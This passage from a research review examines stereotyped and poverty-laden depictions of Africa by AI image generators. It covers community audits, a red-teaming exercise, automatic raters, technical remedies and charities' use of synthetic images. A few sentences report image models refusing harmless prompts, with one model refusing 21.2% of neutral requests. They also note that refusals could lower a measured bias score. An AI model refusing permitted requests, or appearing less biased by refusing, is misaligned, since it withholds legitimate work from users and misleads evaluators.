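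*Back to the Communities* involved 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers planned a checklist for scoring any culture, but dropped it after three online workshops with 34 participants, where specialists in culture warned against a universal test. Instead, small groups rated pictures of their own countries. Each group had a member of the research team from that country and two or three other people from the same culture. Gemini made three pictures from each of 13 prompts for each of eight countries, 312 in all.

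Among participants from the two African countries, Ugandans judged 60% of their pictures demeaning, while Nigerians judged only 3% of theirs demeaning. The Ugandan pictures showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One participant said that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

Raters agreed little or no better than chance on whether a picture was demeaning (alpha was 0.09 among the Ugandans and 0.00 among the Nigerians), so their ratings do not show that Gemini treats Uganda twenty times worse. For example, two Nigerian men found nothing demeaning in a picture of "a person in Nigeria" and were satisfied with it. The one woman in the group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning and was dissatisfied. With three raters, nobody can tell whether sex, residence or personal taste made the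 difference.

High agreement is not always reassuring either. The Irish and Pakistani groups agreed most overall, but each consisted of women of similar age, who may have shared blind spots. The Swiss group has an alpha of 1.00 for both stereotyping and demeaning because its members gave every picture the same answer. They did agree, but the formula divides zero by zero when answers never vary, so the 1.00 is a convention.

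In one workshop, participants prompted an image generator for pictures of children using technology, then African children, then the same scene in a Congolese village. A South African woman thought the village picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British woman objected that the African children looked "very regimented", whereas the children from the first prompt seemed to be in a museum or at some informal activity. It reminded her of pictures from the UN and aid agencies. Their comments are compatible, because one was about accuracy and the other about the contrast between two pictures. Asking only whether the picture was acceptable would have shown that the women disagreed, but not that they were judging different things.

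Across all the groups, participants' emotional ratings did not consistently match their judgements of what was demeaning. Irish participants, for example, laughed at family pictures full of Guinness and reported fairly positive emotions, yet in discussion they described small insults that added up. An audit that combined emotional ratings and judgements of harm in one "sensitivity score" would therefore lose information.

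*Going PLACES* used many more people for a different task, red-teaming, which is a deliberate search for a system's failures. The participants were students at universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and two Indian cities. A student typed a prompt, saw 12 pictures from a mixture of models, and submitted any that seemed harmful, noting the kind of harm and the group it targeted. Faculty supervisors checked the submissions. The exercise produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures, including 6,565 from Ghana and 5,152 from Nigeria.

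Such a collection is good for finding harms that outsiders would not think of. Ghanaian students flagged images of a man waving with his left hand, which people in Ghana frown on, and of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which custom forbids. Only 83 of the prompts also appeared in an earlier online exercise, Adversarial Nibbler, whose participants were mostly North American.

The collection cannot show how often models fail, because students submitted only failures. The universities in Ghana and Nigeria also paid by the prompt, which rewarded finding many failures. Some of the Nigerian prompts, such as "Children receiving UNICEF charity", described a scene of need, so a picture of poor children would not be evidence that the model defaults to poverty. The analysis of new kinds of harm relied on written comments, which came with 21.0% of the Ghanaian submissions but only 0.3% of the Nigerian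 ones. The researchers left Nigeria out of that analysis, so its findings come from Ghana and India.

Searching for harmful pictures can also harm the people who do it. The organisers paid for a counsellor at the Punjab site, and about 39% of the students there used the service. Wallach and colleagues count such consequences as part of a measure's validity. The harm to searchers is also a reason to use software for some of the work.

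### Automatic raters

Software can rate every picture, but its accuracy depends on the question. In the check by Basu and colleagues, four vision-language models ranked pictures by affluence much as people from the countries concerned did, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.76. No Nigerians took part because the team found none available on its crowdsourcing platform. *Going PLACES* had 183 participants in Nigeria through its partnership with the university in Kano, so the absence of Nigerians from the earlier check reflects how Basu's team recruited rather than a shortage of willing Nigerians.

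Software does much worse at judging whether a picture fits a culture. For *CuRe*, Rege and colleagues assembled 300 cultural items from 64 countries, such as dishes, hats and festivals, and hired three people of the relevant nationality to rate the pictures of each item. One question was how likely the picture was to be found in the rater's country. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same question, but its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the image model. It sometimes invented cultural details, for example about Ghanaian jollof rice and the Nigerian musician Femi Kuti.

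Rege and colleagues also tried a method that needs no real photographs, comparing pictures made from an item's name alone with pictures made from its general category. Pictures of "pierogi" were very similar to the model's pictures of dumplings (0.83), which suggests that the model had learned what pierogi are, but pictures of "banku" were much less similar (0.49). The method's correlation with human judgements of cultural fit was no higher than 0.22, and none of the other methods they tried exceeded 0.28.

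The weakness may come partly from the human ratings, since an average of only three people's scores is noisy. The question is also ambiguous, and a rater might give a low score to a correct picture of a rare ceremonial hat because few people wear one. Still, the contrast with the affluence ratings is large, so a program that can detect that a house is shabby may be poor at judging whether it looks Ghanaian.

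Errors that differ between countries are the most serious problem for audits of Africa. If a program labels some share of pictures as poor, a simple correction is

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a program labels 60% of pictured Nigerian homes and 20% of pictured Japanese homes as poor. If it labels 90% of poor homes and 10% of other homes as poor in both countries, the true shares are 62.5% and 12.5%, a gap of 50 points. If it instead mislabels 30% of the Nigerian homes that are not poor, perhaps because it associates red soil with poverty, the true Nigerian share is 50% and the gap shrinks to 37.5 points. Only local raters can supply the Nigerian error rates, but rating a few hundred randomly chosen pictures would give a useful estimate.

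### What viewers come to believe

None of these audits and community studies tested what outsiders believe after seeing the pictures. Their closest evidence on effects is how people from the countries shown reacted. Those reactions are some evidence of harm, especially if feeling demeaned is itself a harm, but the Ugandans' fear that tourists would stay away is a prediction about how other people would behave.

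A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show one random group of viewers a model's usual pictures of Nigerian homes and another group a set matched to real conditions, then ask both what percentage of Nigerian homes are poor. If people's estimates typically vary by 25 points and the researchers want a good chance (80%) of detecting a 5-point difference, they need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 392 people in each group

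Researchers should also ask viewers why they think people in Africa are poor, and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasts. They could have viewers choose between job applicants or holiday destinations to measure behavior as well as beliefs.

Finding no effect would not show that the pictures are harmless, because people see images of Africa for decades and a few more in one sitting may add little to what they already assume. A large effect could also exaggerate what happens in daily life, where viewers pay less attention. Such a test would still provide evidence about whether the pictures affect viewers, which counting more pictures cannot do.

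### What an audit should report

An audit of African subjects should begin by stating and justifying its definition and standard. It should then give the exact prompts, the models and dates, the number of runs, and how often the model refused or failed to draw what the prompt asked for. Refusals can vary widely by subject. In *CuRe*, DALL-E 3 produced nearly all the requested pictures of food but only 33.5% of those of well-known people. Auditors should also keep the pictures and say whether they rated the on-screen version or the downloaded file, because *Back to the Communities* found that faces and clothes in Gemini's pictures could change slightly on download.

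The same team recommends publishing details about the raters, including their age and cultural background. For African countries, the audit should also state whether raters live in the country and whether they live in a city or a village, since residents and emigrants may react differently. Where raters disagree, it should report how their ratings were divided and the reasons they gave, not only an average.

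Auditors also need to choose the comparison carefully. "Volunteer helps children in Norway" is a poor control for white saviour images because the children would probably be white, so the picture could not count as one. A better measure for both countries is whether the helper appears to come from outside the community. A usable finding might be that, in 300 runs of one prompt for Kenya, 93% of the pictures showed an outsider helping passive local children (95% interval 90% to 96%), compared with 4% for Norway, and that most of a panel of Kenyan residents found the Kenyan set demeaning. This would show that the generator depicts the two countries differently and that people from the group depicted object. To claim that the pictures also change how foreigners see Kenyans, the auditors would have to test their effect on foreign viewers.

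## Which technical remedies work

Developers and researchers have tried to change what image generators show at nearly every stage, from the words a user types to the photographs in the training data. A remedy can look successful on the prompts its designers chose and still fail in use, so it should change the pictures for other prompts too. It should follow whatever the user did specify, and it should not replace one cliché with another, such as a slum with a savannah at sunset. It should also work in later models, because developers replace their models so often that a fix to one may soon be obsolete.

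### More specific prompts

Users can ask for the details they want instead of leaving them to the model. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* changed prompts such as "a portrait of a doctor" to "a portrait of a female doctor". The additions mostly worked, but they often made the pictures less varied and lower in quality.

The clearest test of this remedy on poverty concerns India and appears in an appendix to *GeoDiv*. Basu and colleagues wrote prompts that named a level of affluence and generated more pictures for the levels that were rare in the original set. Raters from India judged both sets, and the diversity score for affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1.

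Scores this high mean that the pictures covered the five levels of affluence almost evenly. The models could therefore draw India across most of that range, so inability does not explain their narrow default. But the scores could be expected to rise somewhat once the prompts named the levels, and an even spread does not match the real distribution of affluence in India. The method also suits someone who needs hundreds of pictures better than someone who needs one.

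Naming a more exact place in the prompt seems to help less. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024) write that earlier studies made only minimal gains in variety this way. Similarly, the Ugandan raters in *Back to the Communities* got rural scenes even when the prompt named Kampala.

Specific prompts are also least reliable when the model's default is strong. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, with each set describing one scene. In one set, the first prompt is for "a person sprinting on a track field", the second is for a Black person doing so (the stereotype), and the third is for a white person (the opposite). They generated three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model, and used a vision-language model to judge what each picture showed.

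| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

When the researchers asked for the opposite of the stereotype in the scenes with the strongest default, 31% of the pictures showed the stereotype anyway. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man every time they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". Stable Diffusion 3 had the same problem. The gap between the two kinds of request was 58.6 percentage points where its default was strongest, and there was no gap where it had no default. This makes Midjourney's failure to draw a Black doctor with white patients seem less likely to be peculiar to that product.

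Dai and colleagues deliberately kept scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so their percentages do not apply to ordinary prompts. Their test is also inconclusive about poverty. It includes 73 stereotypes about social class, but Qwen-Image rarely drew both sides of the contrast in a way the vision-language model could recognise. Wealth may be easier to see in a house or a stove, which *GeoDiv* rated, than in a person.

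### Hidden diversity instructions

In 2022, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time, to produce a more diverse range of people when a prompt, such as "firefighter", didn't specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because the share of users who said so could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

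OpenAI disclosed only that it applied the technique "at the system level". *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar methods that researchers have published in more detail. One searches the prompt for an occupation on a list and randomly adds a word such as "male" or "female", so it cannot help with occupations that aren't on the list. The other appends a sentence such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender".

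Shen and colleagues tested the appended sentence on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with portraits of people in 50 occupations. They measured

bias = average, over all pairs of groups, of |share of one group − share of the other|

A score of 0 means every group appears equally often. With two genders, the original model's score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84% to 16%. The sentences about gender and race reduced bias only slightly. The gender score fell to 0.56, or about 78% to 22%, and the race score fell from 0.42 to 0.37.

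OpenAI's change does not seem to have lasted. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that GPT Image 1.5, a much later OpenAI model, drew mostly white people when the prompt left race open, the case the 2022 change was meant to cover. When Dai and colleagues asked four models, including the newer GPT Image 2, for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, all four drew a white couple.

Google's attempt failed more publicly. In February 2024 it enabled its chatbot, Gemini, to generate images of people. Users soon found that Gemini drew Black Vikings and showed German Second World War soldiers as Black and Asian. Google paused the feature on 22 February, after critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

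The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to account for prompts that should clearly not produce a range. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

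Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning worked by adding words to the prompt. Whatever the method, the Viking pictures show what can go wrong when a rule applies to every prompt that doesn't specify race. Neither "a Viking" nor "a football player" specifies race, but the Viking's historical setting makes some images wrong. A rule that varied the wealth of every African scene would have the same weakness, since it could put a villa in a picture of a refugee camp.

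Excessive caution may be harder to notice because it produces no embarrassing pictures. Google's Nano Banana 2, released in 2026, returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral requests in a test by Dai and colleagues. Most of the refused requests were connected with race, religion and occupation. Dai and colleagues do not report why the model refused them. A developer could lower a model's measured bias just by making it refuse the prompts that produce biased pictures.

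Neither company aimed its change at the generators' tendency to show deprivation by default. Varying the race of the people in a picture does not change the dirt road or the broken car.

### Steering the picture as it forms

Askari Hemmat and colleagues left the prompt and the model alone and changed the process that turns noise into a picture. Their method uses the Vendi score, the measure of variety, and works as follows:

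1. The software stores each finished picture.
2. At every fifth step of the next picture, it estimates what the result will look like.
3. It nudges the unfinished picture in whatever direction would make the stored set more varied.
4. It also nudges the picture towards two real photographs of the same kind of object, which keeps the variety realistic.

In simplified form, the adjustment is

nudge = α × (direction that adds variety to the stored pictures) − β × (direction that adds variety to the real photographs)

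The minus sign makes the new picture stay close to the real photographs. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 2.

They tested the method on an early diffusion model with prompts such as "car in Africa", comparing the results with GeoDE's real photographs. Their main score, F1, combines precision (how believable the pictures are) with recall (how much of the real variety they cover):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

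| Method | Average over regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.364 | 0.322 (Africa) |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.384 | 0.354 (West Asia) |
| Nudges towards variety only | 0.399 | 0.356 (Africa) |
| Weakening the region's name | 0.420 | 0.401 (West Asia) |
| Variety and two real photographs | 0.455 | 0.444 (Africa) |

The full method raised Africa's score by 38% and nearly closed the gap between Africa and the average. Precision for Africa improved more (from 0.273 to 0.417) than recall (from 0.395 to 0.476). This is the best measured improvement in pictures of Africa from any of these remedies.

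The real photographs alone raised the average score to 0.446, about nine-tenths of the full gain. Variety alone produced odd shapes and colours and sudden changes of style, such as black-and-white film, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. The researchers kept the photographs separate from the test pictures, but both came from the same collection. The scores may therefore overstate how well the method works, since photographs from one collection tend to share a style. On a second collection, Dollar Street, the average score rose by much less, from 0.448 to 0.497.

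A simpler method, which needs no photographs, is to weaken the influence of the region's name. The software pushes the picture away from what the word "Africa" adds, roughly the reverse of ordinary guidance. The large gain on GeoDE suggests that models give too much weight to place names. However, someone has to know in advance that the name distorts the picture, and too strong a push would presumably produce a car that could be anywhere when the user asked for one in Africa.

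The choice of real photographs used for comparison also affects which remedy looks best. Weakening the region's name had higher precision than the full method on GeoDE but lower precision on Dollar Street. Askari Hemmat and colleagues suggest that this may be because Dollar Street's photographers focused especially on "disadvantaged and isolated areas". A remedy that removes signs of hardship will score worse against pictures chosen partly to show hardship.

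The researchers did not measure poverty itself. They looked through some of the pictures and thought African cars and cooking pots seemed less dilapidated, but they describe this as an early, qualitative impression and accept that a study with human raters is still needed. The method is also tied to one old model, and there is no comparable regional test of it on a current one.

### Editing and fine-tuning the model

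A developer can also change the model itself, so that users need do nothing. Model editing changes selected weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, without a new round of training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edited the weights that connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. To make Stable Diffusion draw more female doctors, for example, they set a new target for the word "doctor":

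target = old response to ("doctor" + α₁ × "male" + α₂ × "female")

They then looked for the weights W that minimise

(error on the words to change) + (error on the words to keep)

The first term measures how far the response to "doctor" is from its target. The second measures how far the responses to other words, such as "teacher", have drifted from their old values. The second term matters because an earlier method that made doctors female could also make teachers female. A single calculation finds the best weights in less than a minute. The software generates test pictures, counts the men and women, adjusts α₁ and α₂ and repeats until the shares are within five percentage points of the target.

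Across 35 occupations, the average gender imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.22. Gandikota and colleagues measured imbalance as the distance from an even split divided by 50%, which for two genders gives the same number as Shen and colleagues' formula. They judged the results for race only by eye because they considered automatic classification too error-prone.

The improvement looks less certain in an independent test. When Shen and colleagues applied the same editing method to their own set of occupations, gender bias fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. They used different prompts and classifiers, so this is not an exact replication, but a method whose results vary so much with the test conditions may not help much with a user's own prompts. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which also measured gender, tested a related method on 37 occupations. It did better than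 Gandikota's when editing one occupation at a time and about equally well when editing many at once.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Shen and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate batches of portraits, and a classifier estimated each person's gender and race. The software then calculated the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the desired share of each group, and the model was trained to make those changes. A penalty discouraged unnecessary changes to the rest of the picture. In the main experiment, they changed only an add-on to the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt.

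In one study, researchers tuned an image generator on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Tuning for gender and race together reduced gender bias from 0.67 to 0.16 (a gender split of about 58% to 42%) and racial bias from 0.42 to 0.09. The pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. Because the test occupations were not used in the tuning, these results are much better evidence that the method works than success on the training prompts would be.

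The effect weakened when the wording changed. On 40 more natural prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Correcting one bias could also worsen another. When the researchers tuned the model for race alone, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Gandikota and colleagues give a reason to expect such side effects. In their pictures, "a black person" was male 48% of the time and "a native american person" 96% of the time, so adding more Native Americans would also add more men.

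Shen and colleagues ran into another problem when they tuned the part of the network that draws the picture. The model learned to produce faces that the classifier counted as one gender but that looked like the other to a person, so the score improved more than the pictures did. Tuning a model with an automatic affluence rating would require a safeguard against the same problem, for instance having people from the country rate the results.

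Both methods date from 2023 and an older kind of network. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use diffusion transformers, for which researchers have had to develop new methods or adapt old ones. Three recent ones are:

- *LightFair* (2025) corrects the text encoder, but of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. On 16 general prompts from real users, the corrected models drew almost the same pictures as before.
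- *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) adjusts the numerical form of the prompt and needs no training. With FLUX, it made gender more varied in heavily skewed occupations such as carpenter and judge, and made race more varied in all the occupations tested.
- *FairFlow* (2026) outperformed the methods it was compared with on FLUX.1-dev for gender, race and the two combined. On Stable Diffusion 3 its clearest lead was for race.

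This line of research has outlasted the models it began with, but the individual fixes have not. LightFair leaves pictures of subjects such as tigers and sunflowers nearly unchanged, which is reassuring for people who want those pictures. It also suggests that a correction aimed at occupations would not change how a model depicts a house in Nigeria.

### Better training data

Changing a model's training pictures is one remedy, but its effects are hard to predict. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the data for DALL-E 2, and *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more pictures of men and fewer of women. The Decoder explains that the filters had removed more pictures of women than of men. OpenAI responded by giving the remaining pictures of women more weight in training. Filtering had changed the frequency of the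 word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, and the reweighting reduced both changes to about 1%.

Reweighting could in principle correct a shortage of ordinary African scenes. In the invented example of the Kenyan kitchens, 80% of the kitchens had a stove, but only 4 of the 16 pictures with "Kenya" in the caption showed one. The weights would be

weight = real share / share among captioned pictures

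or 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.2 for each stove and 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 0.27 for each open fire. The weighted share of stoves would then be 80%. But a developer would need to know the real share, and the model would see the same four stoves over and over, which could replace a stereotyped fire with a stereotyped stove. Adding "Kenya" to the captions of the other 76 stoves would be better, if anyone knew where the photographs came from.

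Locally collected photographs avoid that problem because their location is known. *GeoDiv* used 2,018 photographs from Nigeria from the GeoDE dataset, more than from any of the other 15 countries. This shows that such collections are feasible, but not that training on them would change a model's default. A few thousand photographs are also very few compared with the hundreds of millions used to train a large model.

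The closest tests to retraining on a large local collection used only a handful of photographs. Askari Hemmat and colleagues compared their own method with others, including textual inversion, which teaches a model a new "word" from example pictures. With four photographs per object, textual inversion barely changed the average score on GeoDE (from 0.364 to 0.369) and lowered it on Dollar Street (from 0.448 to 0.425). Their own method also uses real photographs, and taking these from the region in question helped only slightly more than taking them from anywhere in the world. Neither result rules out a benefit from a large local collection, which still needs to be tested.

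### Correcting the prompt revision step

When a commercial product revises a user's prompt and adds a cliché, fixing the image model cannot remove that cliché from the prompt. Urman and colleagues therefore expect that fixing the image model alone may have limited effect, but they leave open whether fixing the revision step is feasible or would be enough.

Fixing only the prompt revision probably would not be enough. Depending on the product, 33–46% of the words that distinguished a country's pictures also distinguished its revised prompts. The rest distinguished only the pictures. This comparison doesn't prove where each word came from, but it suggests that the image model contributes at least as much as the revision does.

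Dai and colleagues tested two ways to reduce stereotypes in pictures generated from neutral prompts. They had a language model rewrite the prompt, and they adjusted the prompt's numerical form. They then gave the results a combined score for bias and faithfulness to the scene. The score improved by up to 9.5 points when they specified the stereotype the prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 points when the method had to find the stereotype in a database.

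A general instruction to avoid stereotypes will therefore probably achieve little. African subjects may be easier to handle than most, since critics have already listed the usual clichés, and a developer could tell the language model not to add poverty, wildlife or white helpers. The instruction would have to cover many clichés, because one that mentioned only poverty might make the pictures more exotic, as revision did for India. Like Google's tuning, it would also need an exception for users who ask for a picture of a drought or an elephant.

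### Few tests on poverty, none on roles

Six of the works above change a model's weights or its internal representation of the prompt. All six deal with how a model depicts kinds of people, mostly by gender or race and in portraits of workers, and none reports a result for poverty. Researchers have practical reasons for this choice, since software can label gender in a portrait fairly easily and an even split is a convenient target, while poverty has no such obvious target.

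The methods could still be adapted to depictions of poverty. Shen and colleagues set a target of 25% older people in every occupation and got 24.8% on average, which shows that the target doesn't have to be an equal split. If someone first measured the real share of poor homes in Nigeria, a researcher could use that share as the target and replace the age classifier with an affluence rater.

Stereotypes about who helps whom are harder to correct, because they depend on the relationship between the people in a picture. Suppose a model draws 100 clinic scenes, each with a white doctor and a Black patient. Half of the people are white and half are Black, so the score for racial bias between those two groups is 0, yet every picture could be a white saviour image. Shen and colleagues tested pictures of two and three people, and racial bias across all faces fell from about 0.45 to between 0.15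 and 0.19. But everyone in a picture had the same occupation, so the test could not measure whether the model still assigned roles by race.

Ranked by the strength of the evidence that they work, with most weight on evidence about places and poverty, the remedies come out as follows:

| Rank | Remedy | Main evidence | Evidence on poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More specific prompts | tests on several models, but unreliable against a strong default | large gain in variety, for India |
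| 2 | Guidance with real photographs | measured gain for Africa, on one old model | researchers' impression only |
| 3 | Fine-tuning | large gains on new occupations, on one old model | none |
| 4 | Editing weights or prompt representations | gains on old and newer models, one much weaker on retesting | none |
| 5 | Correcting revised prompts | small gains unless told the stereotype | none |
| 6 | Hidden diversity instructions | small gains, and one public failure | none |
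| 7 | Locally collected training data | no direct test of retraining | none |

Specific prompts rank first, even though they leave the work to the user and don't help anyone who types a short prompt. A remedy can also rank low because it hasn't been tested enough, and local training data might still prove to be the best remedy.

### The objection to technical fixes

Some critics think the search for such remedies is a distraction. Alenichev and colleagues argue in *The elephant in the room* that adjusting data and algorithms offers only "a short-term 'comforting' solution". They say this approach overlooks or even hides the millions of real photographs the models were trained on and the history of exploitation behind them. They would rather invest in photojournalism by local people and, in the long run, create conditions in which abusive pictures of global health become obsolete.

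In Africa Is a Country, Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens compare Gemini's Black Vikings with Midjourney's Black slave traders and a picture of a Black King Leopold II, the Belgian monarch whose rule in Congo killed and maimed hundreds of thousands of people. Each picture misrepresents history by putting a Black face in a traditionally white role. Companies decide what to fix based on what they regard as harmful. Alenichev and colleagues add that Midjourney blocked prompts that only hinted at nudity, in the name of respectful representation, but readily drew slave owners.

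The three researchers initially kept the slavery pictures to themselves, so the public could not object to them, and the contrast with the outcry over Gemini therefore has limited significance. The example still shows that including more Black faces does not necessarily make an account of the past fairer, and that an audit counting only faces would have rated Gemini's soldiers as an improvement.

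The claim that technical fixes hide the archive of older images is harder to support. It would be true if better pictures made people less willing to examine the old ones or to pay African photographers, but the critics offer no evidence of this, and the Gemini episode drew much attention to how companies adjust their models. People already use generated pictures, and someone who needs an illustration of a Kenyan clinic now cannot wait for the legacy of colonial photography to fade. A modest improvement in a model's default output would affect everyone who uses it.

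The two approaches also overlap, because photographs by local journalists are what a developer would need for better training data or for the guidance method. The photographers would have to agree and be paid. The same critics expect Africans and the diaspora to build image generators that at least reduce the bias, and point out that some already do.

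## Synthetic images in charity campaigns

Donors see an image generator's defaults only when an agency publishes the pictures. Between November 2025 and January 2026 the Saltways, a British company that makes films for charities, surveyed 116 people in charity communications and fundraising. According to Bracegirdle's *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery* (2026), 19 of their organisations were using AI images, 10 were considering it, and 18 had tried such images and stopped. Just over half had no plans to use them. In *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (2026), Bracegirdle, who founded the company, writes that the most common reason for using them was to protect privacy, especially that of children and survivors of abuse. Users also mentioned tight budgets and deadlines.

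### When the sufferer does not exist

Jorgen Lissner objected that pity images exposed a real child's suffering to strangers. AI-generated images avoid this because the child is invented, so no survivor has to relive an assault in front of a camera or risk neighbours seeing the picture on Facebook. Plan International, a children's charity, used this argument to defend a 2023 video in which its Dutch branch campaigned against child marriage with AI-generated images of a girl with a black eye and a pregnant teenager. A spokesperson said the pictures were meant to protect "the privacy and dignity of real girls", as Down (2025) reported for The Guardian in *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*.

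Asking for consent also gives people some power over the image. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells its photographers, in *Ethical Content-Gathering For Public Communications*, to offer people several chances to refuse and to explain how they can withdraw consent later. Nobody in a synthetic image can refuse, correct a mistake or receive credit. An agency that uses one avoids having to ask for consent, but does without the person most likely to notice errors in the picture.

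That loss matters because the picture still depicts a group. In *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025) argues that such images objectify whole peoples and places and exploit their experiences. Exploitation is hard to establish when no individual took part, but a picture can cause representational harm without showing a real person. The Ugandan participants in *Back to the Communities* found most of Gemini's pictures of their country demeaning, although the people in them did not exist.

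Some synthetic images illustrate the story of a real person, who can be consulted about them. In *The ethics of using AI imagery*, Hann describes a project in which artists and refugees used AI together to reconstruct the refugees' experiences. Refugees who take part can point out errors in the images, which makes the project much easier to defend than a stock picture of an unnamed child.

Agencies can also protect someone's identity without AI. ICRC photographers may blur a face or choose an angle that hides it. For Staying Put, a British charity that supports survivors of domestic abuse, the Saltways made an animated film that a survivor helped to storyboard. Bracegirdle has a commercial interest in recommending such films, but the example shows that a wish for anonymity alone does not justify an AI picture.

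### Cheap pictures and lost commissions

Kershaw's *Compared to What?* is the best defence of synthetic images by someone who has used them. It is about Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity for families who lack beds and other basic furniture. In November 2022 the charity sent donors a postcard with AI-generated pictures of such families, under the title "The Picture Isn't Real, But The Reality Is". The campaign cost $600. A photographic one would have cost about $60,000, which the charity would never have spent. It had never photographed clients in their homes and had previously shown only empty rooms, so in Kershaw's view the choice was between AI images and no images of people.

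The campaign avoided several common faults. The title disclosed that the pictures were artificial, the pictures were based on stories that clients had written and submitted over twenty years, and no photographer lost a commission. Kershaw doesn't say how much the postcard raised. The argument doesn't apply to a large agency that already sends photographers to Kenya or Sudan, because that agency has real photographs to compare with the AI pictures.

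Cost matters most to small organisations. At the panel discussion that Sadki describes, Alenichev said that they turn to AI because they are poor, while some large ones refuse it on ethical grounds even though their own older photographs "polluted the datasets". It is fair to point out that large organisations can more easily afford to refuse AI, but a small organisation's lack of money doesn't make its images any less stereotyped.

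The money an agency saves with AI images would often have gone to a photographer, in many cases a local one. Barollier (2026) writes in *Real stories deserve real images* that Gavi, an international organisation that funds vaccines in poorer countries, relies on nearly 100 freelancers for stories from those countries. Andrew Okello, a documentary photographer in Uganda, told Hann that AI images "isolate the real beneficiaries of NGO programming". Nobody seems to have counted how many commissions photographers have lost to AI. If African photographers lose work, they will also take fewer of the ordinary local pictures that could correct the models' defaults.

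### From Amnesty to the United Nations

Amnesty International faced a backlash for publishing AI-generated pictures of protesters in Colombia, even though it had labelled them as AI-generated, as Jumbert (2024) recounts in *The AI Dilemma*. According to TechHQ's *Amnesty International faces backlash for use of AI-generated images*, Amnesty wanted to protect real protesters, who could still face prosecution. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company Eset, replied that such images weaken true reporting. This objection applies more strongly to Amnesty than to Furniture Bank, because Amnesty's work depends on people believing its evidence of abuse. A government accused of police violence could use the artificial pictures to dismiss the real ones.

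The United Nations went further in 2024, when it posted a YouTube video with AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in war. They included AI-generated testimony from a Burundian woman, who described how three men raped her in 1993 and left her to die. The UN removed the video after Down asked about it, and a spokesperson said that it mixed real footage with "near-real artificially generated content". Mixing the two is worse than using either alone, because viewers who recognise some of the footage as real have a reason to believe the rest. Plan's child-marriage video was still online in October 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025).

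The World Health Organization (WHO) has also used AI-generated campaign images. In an earlier article, Sadki demanded that the WHO, Plan and the UN take responsibility for such campaigns instead of blaming the software. Someone at each organisation approved the pictures, so the demand is reasonable whatever the model's defaults were.

### Pictures of poverty for sale

An agency can also license AI-generated images from stock-photo sites. Down found dozens that showed extreme poverty, on sites including Adobe Stock and Freepik. One was captioned "Photorealistic kid in refugee camp". Another, which Adobe licensed for about £60, was captioned "Caucasian white volunteer provides medical consultation to young black children in African village". That caption describes a white saviour image almost exactly, and the seller presumably expected it to attract buyers.

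Benest notes that the sites clearly mark these pictures as AI-generated. Donors may not know this, however, if the buyer leaves out the label. Benest also found a picture whose caption describes a young mother in "the chaos of war in Africa", although the café behind her is intact. Future models will probably avoid such obvious mistakes, but captions could still treat Africa as one place at war.

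Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told Down that responsibility lies with the people who use the images, not the platform. Freepik's users make the pictures and can earn a fee when customers license them. Abela said that trying to change this was "like trying to dry the ocean". Demand helps explain why people make the pictures, but Freepik chooses what it sells. It had already tried to make its pictures of lawyers and chief executives more diverse, so it can intervene. Adobe declined to comment.

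### "Poverty porn 2.0"

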